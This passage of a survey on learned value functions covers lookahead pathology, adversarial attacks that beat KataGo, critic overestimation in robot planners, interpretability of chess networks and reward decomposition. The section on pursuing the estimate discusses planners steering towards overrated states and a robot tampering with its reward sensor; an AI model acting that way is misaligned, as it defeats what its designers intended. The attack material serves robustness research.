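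*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, reports that the pathology is infrequent in practice. But Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. It was strongest where there were many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions had unrelated values and the evaluation could take only a few distinct values.

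Monte Carlo tree search can have the same problem, even though it averages leaf values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studies games in which a won position may have only one winning move. Suppose every position has two moves, and exactly one of them wins whenever the player to move is in a won position. Two levels below a won starting position, the first player is still winning in all the positions that follow the winning move and in half of those that follow the losing move. Six levels down, the shares are 69% and 66%. A search that spreads its visits evenly over such a tree would find almost no difference between the two moves at that depth, even if every leaf value were correct.

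In their experiments, the search often made good decisions with a small tree and worse ones with a tree of thousands of positions. This pathology appeared at every setting they tried when every wrong move in a won position lost the game, and almost disappeared when only half of the wrong moves did. About 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled were close to the case where every wrong move loses. But they did not show the pathology in chess itself, and their search had no policy network. AlphaZero's network directs most visits to a few promising moves, which should keep the average closer to the result of good play.

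### How an attacker beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns and searches much as AlphaZero does, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to find positions that KataGo misjudges.

The attacker started with random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The attacker's tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The attacker learned only from its own turns, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so training began with an early version of KataGo. As the attacker's win rate rose, it moved on to later versions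 and then to versions with more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass and trained a new attacker. This one builds a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds, then encircles KataGo's surrounding stones and captures them. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

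The table shows how this *cyclic attack* fared against KataGo without the restriction on passing. One *visit* is one round of tree search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but search clearly reduced the problem and did not eliminate it.

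Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it beats KataGo because KataGo's value estimates are badly wrong in these positions. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate could stay high for many moves after the loss had become unavoidable. Averaging the leaf values cannot help much here, because the leaves all contain the same ring of stones and the network overrates them in the same way. Search corrects the estimate only when it gets close enough to the capture.

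The fault extends beyond a single memorised sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The attacking program also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against.

A KataGo developer offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the research group FAR.AI. Rings of stones are rare in self-play, so the network has few examples to learn from, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough.

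### New defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

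| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

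The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The attacker that won 81% after nine rounds won only 4% at 4,096 visits, but training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The result for the vision transformer is evidence against the idea that the original type of network caused the fault. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

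The gift attack exploits a different error. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape that is usually harmless, but a rule against repeating positions then forbids the recapture it needs. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when the rule changed. The sequence takes only two or three moves, so search corrects this error more easily than the cyclic one.

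A later design mixes the two types of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that this design cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games from the original study. The adversarially trained versions of KataGo also passed this kind of test, against a known attack. The result does not show how the design would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

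### Robot planners and their critics

A robot's planner can find errors in its critic even without an opponent looking for them. Hong, Pajarinen and Peters (2019), in *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a planner that tries random actions in a learned model will often simulate states the robot could never reach, such as physically impossible ones. The critic has no training data for such states, so its estimates may be far off, and the planner acts on the highest estimate.

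They suggested two remedies. The planner can draw its candidate actions from a trained policy, which keeps the simulation closer to states the robot has visited. It can also average the actions of its best few plans instead of carrying out the best one, so that a single overestimate has less influence. But if one good plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run into it.

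A planner that uses a trained policy can still overestimate values. TD-MPC2 is a robot planner that learns its model, policy and critic together. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) compared its critic's estimates with the returns the policy collected over 100 episodes. The overestimates were tolerable in simple tasks. In tasks with many joints to control, such as making a humanoid with hands run, they were very large and did not shrink as training continued. TD-MPC2 still did well on some tasks, but it learned slowly and performed poorly on the hardest ones.

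A likely cause is that the planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, while the critic learns the value of the actions the policy would choose. Where the two differ, the data contain no outcome that would correct the critic. *DPMPC* (2026) divides the critic's error into two parts:

V̂ − V_planner = (V̂ − V_policy) + (V_policy − V_planner)

The first part is the error in estimating the policy's value. The second is the difference between following the policy and following the planner, and it disappears when the two behave alike. Two earlier methods, BMPC and BOOM, train the policy to imitate the planner. *DPMPC* argues that the usual policy network cannot imitate the planner well, because the planner's choices may cluster around several actions and the network can describe only one cluster. *DPMPC* therefore uses a more flexible diffusion model. *TD-M(PC)²* instead constrains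 the policy during training.

### Pessimism and its price

Another remedy is to train several critics and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a value may be wrong. Suppose three critics give one leaf values of 4, 5 and 6, and another leaf values of 2, 5 and 11. The second leaf has the higher average, 6 compared with 5. But if the planner subtracts the standard deviation from each average, the first leaf scores 4.2 and the second 2.3, so the planner chooses the first. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to a robot planner's leaf values.

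A planner can also score a leaf higher when the critics disagree about its value. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel, 2019) used disagreement this way to encourage exploration, as POLO does. It also used disagreement to decide how far to plan, simulating further ahead where the critics were less certain. But when the world changed, for example because a joint stopped working, the critics could still agree on values that were now wrong. The planner therefore also checked the Bellman error, which did rise after such changes.

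A planner can also be barred from choices for which it has little data. Segan and colleagues tried this with their drafting program by forbidding any choice that completed a trio seen fewer than 25 times. In the simulated worlds, the rule usually lowered the chance of winning by 2.2 to 2.7 points, more than the 1.6 points lost to the value function's errors. Rare teams were often good, and the rule excluded those too. Training the program's policy network under the same rule reduced the drop from 2.6 points to 1.1.

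Offline learning methods that lower the value of unfamiliar actions did not do better. Two of them stayed closer to human drafts, but the researchers estimated that they won only about 42% to 44% of games. A third, which applied a milder penalty, produced rare teams 92% of the time. Such penalties help when value estimates are less accurate in unfamiliar states, but the researchers could not detect that difference in this game.

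### Pursuing the estimate instead of the reward

Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, conclude more broadly from this kind of error that a planner pursues what its value function scores highly, and that calling it a reward maximiser is a mistake. Training ties the planner's leaf values to the reward only in situations like those the system has met. Many functions would fit those situations equally well but differ elsewhere. A planner that searches widely will find states to which its value function gives a high value and will steer towards them, whether or not they bring reward.

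As a simple example, if someone painted a worthless corridor in the colour that the network at the junction responds to, the planner would choose that corridor. The argument is weaker when the planner can calculate most of the score from the true reward, as it can when rewards come early and the simulation is long.

The difference between estimate and reward can sometimes be helpful. Suppose a robot could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that measures reward. If the robot has never done this, its value function may assign tampering a low value, and the planner then won't choose it. Supporters of the argument compare this to a person who avoids heroin even though it would be intensely rewarding.

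The main reply is that further learning corrects these errors. When a planner visits a state it overrates, it receives less than predicted, and the TD error lowers the estimate. Suppose a state is worth 5 but has an estimate of 20, and the best alternative has a correct estimate of 8. If each visit removes a tenth of the error, the estimate falls below 8 after 16 visits and the planner changes its choice. Search speeds up the correction because it leads the system to its largest overestimates. It doesn't help with underestimates, though, since if a third state is worth 12 but has an estimate of 6, the planner may never visit it and discover the error.

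The reply holds only if the system keeps learning while it acts. KataGo's weights did not change between games, so the same attack kept working. The system must also be able to recover from its mistakes. Lu and colleagues studied simulated robots that nobody resets after a failure, and a robot that fell over in pursuit of a short-term gain could struggle to get up and continue learning. Corrections must also carry over to similar states, but KataGo learned to handle some rings of stones and still lost to others. Finally, the data must include outcomes that test the estimates. A lack of such outcomes may be why the estimates of TD-MPC2's critic stayed too high despite continued practice.

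Even when all of this holds, learning only makes the value function better at predicting the reward that the system receives. If the designer specified the wrong reward, more experience will not correct that mistake.

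## What has been found inside learned value functions

Another program found the fault in KataGo's value estimates by searching for positions that exposed it. Researchers can also study a network directly, by reading its internal activations or changing its input and observing the output. Much of this work concerns chess. Players have spent centuries naming the features that make a position good or bad, and older chess programs compute many of those features with exact formulas.

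### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

A *probe* is a simple model trained to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero's chess network, which had learned only by playing against itself. The network passes each position through 20 blocks of layers, then uses the last block's output to compute move probabilities and a value for the position.

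The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated about 200 concepts for them. Some were yes-or-no facts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores from the hand-written evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, such as king safety, or mobility, which depends on how many squares the pieces attack. For each numerical concept and each block, they fitted a probe of the form

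ĉ = w · z + b

where z is the list of the block's 16,384 activations and w is a list of weights. The fitting procedure minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations and cannot do much chess calculation of its own. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions, and the researchers tested it on others.

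They scored the numerical probes by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers also trained control probes on the board position and on a network with random weights. If a concept is much easier to read from the trained network than from either control, training must have made it more accessible. Probes trained to predict random labels scored 0.

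Many concepts were hard to read from either the board or the untrained network, but became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Accuracy usually stopped rising by the tenth block. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer version of the work, reported an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish 8's total score after ten blocks, from 64,000 steps onwards. At an r² of 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores, so its predictions still differ a good deal from Stockfish's scores.

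A network may represent a concept even when the probe's score is low. Suppose part of the network marks the square on which a queen can be captured. The capture could happen on any of 64 squares, and the penalty may lead the probe to use only those where captures are most common. The probe would then miss captures on the other squares, even though the network represents them. Concepts about pawns often scored badly, and McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty is the reason, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

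### Predicting the value from human concepts

A concept can be readable from a network without having any effect on its value output. McGrath and colleagues therefore also worked in the opposite direction and used human concepts to predict the value:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as AlphaZero's value output. The six concepts, all from Stockfish 8, were material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. Imbalance compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable.

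This formula resembles Shannon's, except that its weights describe a network someone else trained. Suppose material had a weight of 0.8 and king safety 0.4. For a player one standard deviation ahead in material and one behind in king safety, with everything else equal, the formula would give tanh(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.38.

The researchers fitted the formula to copies of the network saved at different points in training. At the start, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space did by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but became large only from about 32,000. Imbalance never mattered much. In a simpler formula that used only piece counts, the weights roughly matched Shannon's piece values after 128,000 steps.

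The exact timings are less certain than the order. The 2021 version put the first use of material at 16,000 steps and described space as arriving late with a low weight. Both versions report that material came before king safety and mobility.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion by comparing games between the saved copies, before he had seen these results. The copy from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 games to the copy from 32,000. The 32,000-step copy evaluated attacks on the king poorly and won only one of 100 games against the copy from 64,000.

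It is harder to establish how much of the value the six concepts explain, because the main text of both versions gives the formula's weights but no r² for its fit. The figure of 0.75 measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score, not how well the formula fits. The formula must leave something out, since it only adds up six scores and so cannot express, for example, that an exposed king matters more when the opponent also has many threats.

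The later blocks are a likely source of the remainder. Most concepts become no easier to read after the tenth block, so the other ten must be computing something else, some of which may concern the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues also used an algorithm that found 36 recurring patterns of activation in each block without being given any concepts. Some patterns in the early blocks tracked diagonal moves or counted the opponent's pieces that could reach a square, but the researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks.

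Stockfish has used both a hand-written formula and a neural network to evaluate positions. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, applied probes and simple fitted formulas to both and found that the two evaluators differ in the knowledge they contain. The terms of the hand-written formula therefore only partly describe the network.

### Marking the pieces that matter

A *saliency map* scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. In the simplest method, called occlusion, a researcher removes one piece from the board and records how much the value changes.

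Maps of this kind can look convincing without being accurate, so Pálsson tested several methods for making them on the value output of an AlphaZero-style network for Breakthrough, a board game in which a player wins by getting a piece to the far side. One test removed a piece and played on. Removing a piece the map marks as vital should change the result more often than removing one it marks as unimportant. Another test checked whether the map gave a high score to the piece that went on to win the game. Methods that rely on the network's internal structure had shortcomings that methods using only its inputs and outputs did not.

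Pálsson then fitted a second model to predict the saliency scores from facts about each piece. The most useful predictor was the row the piece had reached. Whether the piece was the furthest forward and whether other pieces supported it also helped. All three are sensible things to value in Breakthrough, and the saliency map alone would not have shown that they mattered.

Removing pieces from a chess position cannot show the importance of an empty square, such as one that a rook attacks through. It may also produce a position unlike any in training, and part of the change in value may come from the network not having been trained on such positions.

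### Changing one fact at a time

Changing one fact about a chess position without changing others is difficult because many concepts depend on each other. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the edit changes two concepts at once.

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft, makes such edits easier. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that gathers materials, makes tools and looks for diamonds. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for each health point it gains and minus 0.1 for each it loses. As in Dreamer, a policy network chooses the actions without planning, and a critic estimates returns during training.

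After 10 billion training steps, the researchers froze the critic and recorded 10,000 new episodes. They then edited recorded states and checked whether the critic's values were in the order that the game's rules imply.

| What the researchers changed | Expected order | States tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
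| Iron and stone pickaxe, each present or absent | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe plant replaced by an unripe one | Higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water, health and thirst | Water adds most when the agent is weak and thirsty | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Visible cows, health and hunger | Cows add most when the agent is weak and hungry | 9,692 | 83.2% |
| Inventories swapped between early and late states | Late inventory lowers both values | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% |

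Random values would pass the plant test half the time and the first two tests a quarter of the time, so the critic has learned something about each. But the first two tests do not prove that it represents the rule linking the tool to the material. A critic that added 0.5 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe would pass them without connecting the two, because it would give its highest value in the four cases, 0.7, when both were present.

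Naderi and colleagues' partial answer is that extra items normally lower this critic's estimates. A more direct test would check whether a diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe. The water and food tests make this kind of comparison, and the critic usually passed them. The diamond test also covers only moments just before the agent collected a diamond, so it does not show how the critic values one several steps away.

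The inventory swap showed that the critic uses the agent's inventory to track progress. In one plotted episode, the critic's estimate started high and was close to zero by step 300, when the agent had completed almost every achievement except finding a diamond. The agent has no memory, so it cannot count the rewards it has already received, but its inventory fills up as it earns them. The researchers took one state from a fifth of the way through each episode and one from four fifths of the way through, and swapped only the inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, both states had a lower estimate with the late inventory than with the early one.

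This shortcut works in ordinary play because an agent with many tools has usually collected the rewards for making them. If someone handed the agent a full set of tools at the start, those rewards would still be available and the critic would probably underestimate the return. The shortcut can also hide other knowledge. A wooden pickaxe lets the agent mine stone, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone alone.

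### Episodes that ended in lava

The agent ended 69.0% of the recorded episodes by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of those episodes, and food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%.

Naderi and colleagues trace this to the reward. Once the agent has completed every achievement, only changes in health can bring further rewards. If it loses a point of health now and regains it ten steps later, the discounted total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Starvation is worse because it takes away one point after another. Lava ends the episode without penalty, so walking into it has a return of 0 and is the best choice available.

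The researchers call states with negative estimates "depressed", but the arithmetic explains the behaviour without that comparison, though not in every case. More than a quarter of the estimates before the agent entered lava were not negative, and 64.2% of the episodes without a diamond also ended in lava, although finding one would have brought a reward of 1. The agent may have had too little chance of finding one before it starved, or it may have learned imperfectly.

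To test their account, the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. It stopped ending its episodes this way and became significantly better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. Each version had only one training run, but the change supports the view that the original reward was the problem. The critic's negative estimates were a useful clue to this mistake in the task's design.

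### Splitting a chess network into features

Probes and edits can test only the concepts that a researcher thinks of. In another approach, an algorithm splits a network's computation into parts, and people then work out what each part responds to. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's training method but uses a transformer network.

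A unit in such a network often takes part in several unrelated computations, so the researchers trained substitutes for the network's layers. Each substitute approximates a layer's output with a long list of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. One kind of substitute replaces the layers that process each square separately, and the other replaces the attention layers, which move information between squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two kinds of feature scored 4.15 and 3.73 on average, while ordinary units scored 2.05.

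One feature near the end of the network seems to signal a high value. The network's value output was above 0.8 in 89.9% of the cases where the feature was active (its *precision*), but the feature was active in only 41.6% of the cases where the value was above 0.8 (its *recall*). Other features must therefore signal the high value in most of those cases. A matching feature for values below −0.8 had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 77.7%. Neither feature explains much, because knowing that a feature is active when the value is high or low does not show what made the value high or low.

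The researchers also studied a position in which White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. To find out why, they altered individual features and measured the effect on the probability of the mating move.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
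| Cut the links through which three features register the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Copy the feature for the black rook's protection onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Switch off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove that pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The first two changes make sense, because the mate works only if the bishop guards the queen and the rook does not protect h7. The effect of the g2 pawn is stranger, since the pawn plays no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn.

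These pathways explain Leela's move probabilities but not its value output. Leela computes the two separately at the end of the network, so a feature that raises a move's probability may have little effect on the position's value. The researchers could use the same technique to trace the value by measuring each feature's effect on that output instead. The detailed findings also come from selected positions in a single network, and the researchers could not interpret some features.

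### Future moves inside the network

Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the chess network Leela represents later moves, which it would not need to do if it chose moves purely by recognising patterns in the current position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) describe that evidence in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and repeat the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

The tests concern the third move of the solution, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In the first test, researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations, one square at a time, into a run on the original. The square where the third move would land had far more effect on the choice of the first move than most other squares did. In the second, they cut a single connection that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands,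 and this too made the correct first move less likely. In the third, a probe identified the third move from the activations with up to 90% accuracy.

Sandmann and colleagues then looked at how the network's top-ranked move changes from layer to layer. They passed the activations after each layer straight to the move output, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting moves made sense, and playing strength rose with depth. But in some puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer and not in the final output. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them.

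The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and in 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the one connection had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 in the same part of the network. Later layers overrode the result, increasingly favouring moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats, while most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, many more than with random directions.

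The value output did better than the move output. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave the position after the correct move a higher chance of winning than the position after the network's top-ranked move. A planner that compared these two moves by looking one step ahead would therefore have chosen correctly in those puzzles. The complete program, which searches, also recovers such solutions if it has enough time.

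These findings make it harder to separate a planner from its value function. If a network represents moves that have not yet happened, its estimate at the point where the simulation stops may already include some look-ahead. A list of the positions the planner simulated would then omit part of the calculation behind its choice. Leela's move and value outputs share most of its network, so the value may draw on the same look-ahead, but the tests measured only the look-ahead's effect on moves.

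AlphaZero shows traces of this as well. McGrath and colleagues could read from its network whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, and accuracy rose through all the blocks. They also examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore an unfinished exchange because its search continues until the exchange is over. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate the outcome itself because its search may stop halfway through an exchange.

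Training can move knowledge from the search into the network. Pálsson describes a study by Lovering and colleagues of an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex. During training, the program could use a concept correctly with search before probes could find it in the network. The network's fixed number of layers still limits how far it can look ahead without search.

### Present in the network, or used by it

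A concept can be easy to read from a network that makes little use of it. Pálsson tested this by training versions of Stockfish's network, each on data with one concept removed. Each version played against the original, and the loss in playing strength measured how useful the concept was. The accuracy of a linear probe was only moderately correlated with this usefulness. Comparing the accuracy of a small neural network probe on the original and impaired versions was a better guide.

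Linear probes can also miss information. Pálsson trained a network to compress chess positions and then rebuild them. Any information that survived in the rebuilt positions must have been in the compressed ones, but the linear probe did not detect some of it.

Altering a network's activations gives better evidence of cause, but it may put the network in a state that no real position would produce, and it may change more than the researcher intended. The adjustment that recovered Leela's forgotten puzzles also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must have done more than remove an override. On the main test set, the adjusted network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

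A feature can matter even if switching it off changes little. For example, Leela represents the bishop's control of h7 across features in several layers, so removing any one has only a weak effect. When Lin and colleagues pushed against all three features they had found, at twice the usual strength, the probability of the mating move fell to 0.7%.

### Concepts that people have no name for

All these methods depend on a person recognising what a network has computed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented a concept as a list of weights v over the network's activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse one, and looked for the v with the smallest total weight such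 that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the worse one. The solution is a pattern that is at least as strong in the good plan as in the bad one. They reversed the inequality to find patterns that good plans avoid.

Fewer than 2% of the patterns passed both of the researchers' tests. The first test kept only patterns that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6%. The second removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

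Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no names or explanations, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

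The study counted a puzzle as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. By that measure, the grandmasters' combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for surprising moves.

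The concepts are better evidence about AlphaZero's plans than about its value output. The search that separated good lines from bad ones uses both the value output and the move probabilities, and some of the concepts came from a layer used only to compute the move probabilities.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen back to begin a slow regrouping on the other side of the board, although most players would continue a promising attack on the black king. The researchers describe the concept behind this move roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. Another concept links two puzzles in which a quiet move prepares an unusual sacrifice many moves later. The same list of weights fits both, but the researchers say it may not be clear to a person exactly what the two positions have in common.

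## Making a value estimate say what it predicts

Probes and features describe what an ordinary value network has computed. A designer can also train the value function to keep information that a single number leaves out, or restrict it to a form that people can read.

### What a single number leaves out

At the junction, state s₃ has a value of 9. With γ = 0.9, many different futures would give the same value.

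| What happens after s₃ | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the first step, then a certain reward of 10 | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Nothing on the first step, then a 50% chance of 20 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 | 9 |
| A reward of 9 on the first step | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing on the first step, then a reward of 15 and a penalty of 5 | 0.9 × (15 − 5) | 9 |
| Nothing on the first step, then a fork where the policy picks at random between 20 and 0 | 0.9 × (20 + 0)/2 | 9 |

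A planner that compares only expected returns can treat these states alike. But a person may want to know that the second future yields nothing half the time, or that a better choice at the fork would double the value. Nobody can distinguish these cases by analyzing the number 9 alone.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield make the same point with a short proof. Two actions lead from the start to different states, and the best reward available from each state is 2. Both actions and the starting state are therefore worth 2, so the values don't show which route the system will take. Simulating the policy would reveal the route, but not which future the value estimate was based on, and the two can differ when the estimate is wrong.

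### Keeping the parts of a sum

The simplest remedy is to store the parts of each value next to its total. *Explainable dynamic programming* (Erwig and Kumar, 2021) does this for exact calculations such as finding the shortest route. Each road has four costs instead of one. The program adds up each kind of cost separately but compares routes by their totals, so it chooses the same route as it would with single costs.

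In their example, the best route from city 1 to city 4 goes through cities 2 and 5. A user asks why the program's route does not go through city 3.

| Cost | Through cities 2 and 5 | Through city 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 20 | 17 | +3 |
| Traffic | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Weather | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Construction | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Total | 30 | 31 | −1 |

The chosen route is worse on distance, weather and construction by 5 altogether but better on traffic by 6, so its total is better by only 1. The program can therefore explain its choice with one word, "traffic", because that advantage outweighs the three disadvantages combined. The table also shows that the choice is fragile, since the other route would win if traffic added more than 1 to the chosen route's total.

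Erwig and Kumar call such an answer a *minimal dominating set*, meaning a set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages but would not if any one advantage were removed. A decision can have several such sets, so two correct explanations of the same choice may contain different reasons.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

A learned value function can keep its parts too. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types, such as a fuel cost and a landing bonus. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the action value splits in the same way:

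Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Here Q_c is the expected return from rewards of type c alone. The explanation for choosing action a over action b is the list of differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

Long lists of advantages and disadvantages need shortening. Suppose a delivery robot's chosen action is ahead of an alternative by 1.5 on deliveries, 1.2 on safety and 0.1 on smoothness, and behind by 1.8 on time and 0.7 on energy. Deliveries and safety together give 2.7, which exceeds the total disadvantage of 2.5, so the explanation can leave out smoothness. If a user asks why the explanation needs safety, the answer is that deliveries alone give only 1.5, which is less than the 1.8 lost on time.

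The parts are meaningful only if they all describe the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore train every component towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in the next state. An earlier method, HRA, lets each component use its own favourite action instead. In a small grid world, this left the system directly below a treasure, walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have given 15 and ended the episode. After a bump into the wall, however, the treasure component still gave the return of taking the treasure, while the gold component gave the return of fetching some gold. The sum counted both, so bumping into the wall had a higher value than taking the treasure.

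Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components converge to their correct values when they share a next action and the system stores them in a table. In the grid world, the researchers could calculate the exact components, and the learned ones were very close to them.

The components also revealed two faults in a simulated lunar lander. Near the landing pad, the real penalty for crashing hardly affected the choice of action. The differences in value between actions came almost entirely from *shaping rewards*, extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, here for low speed and closeness to the pad. In the HRA version, some components had large positive values even though their rewards could only be negative. The training algorithm had produced small positive estimates early on, and bootstrapping had amplified them. A total value can be positive or negative, so its sign would not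 have revealed the error.

The same split works for a planner, because if the leaf value has components, so does every plan's H-step score. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies reward components to the critics of actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy network, and uses them to diagnose faults during design.

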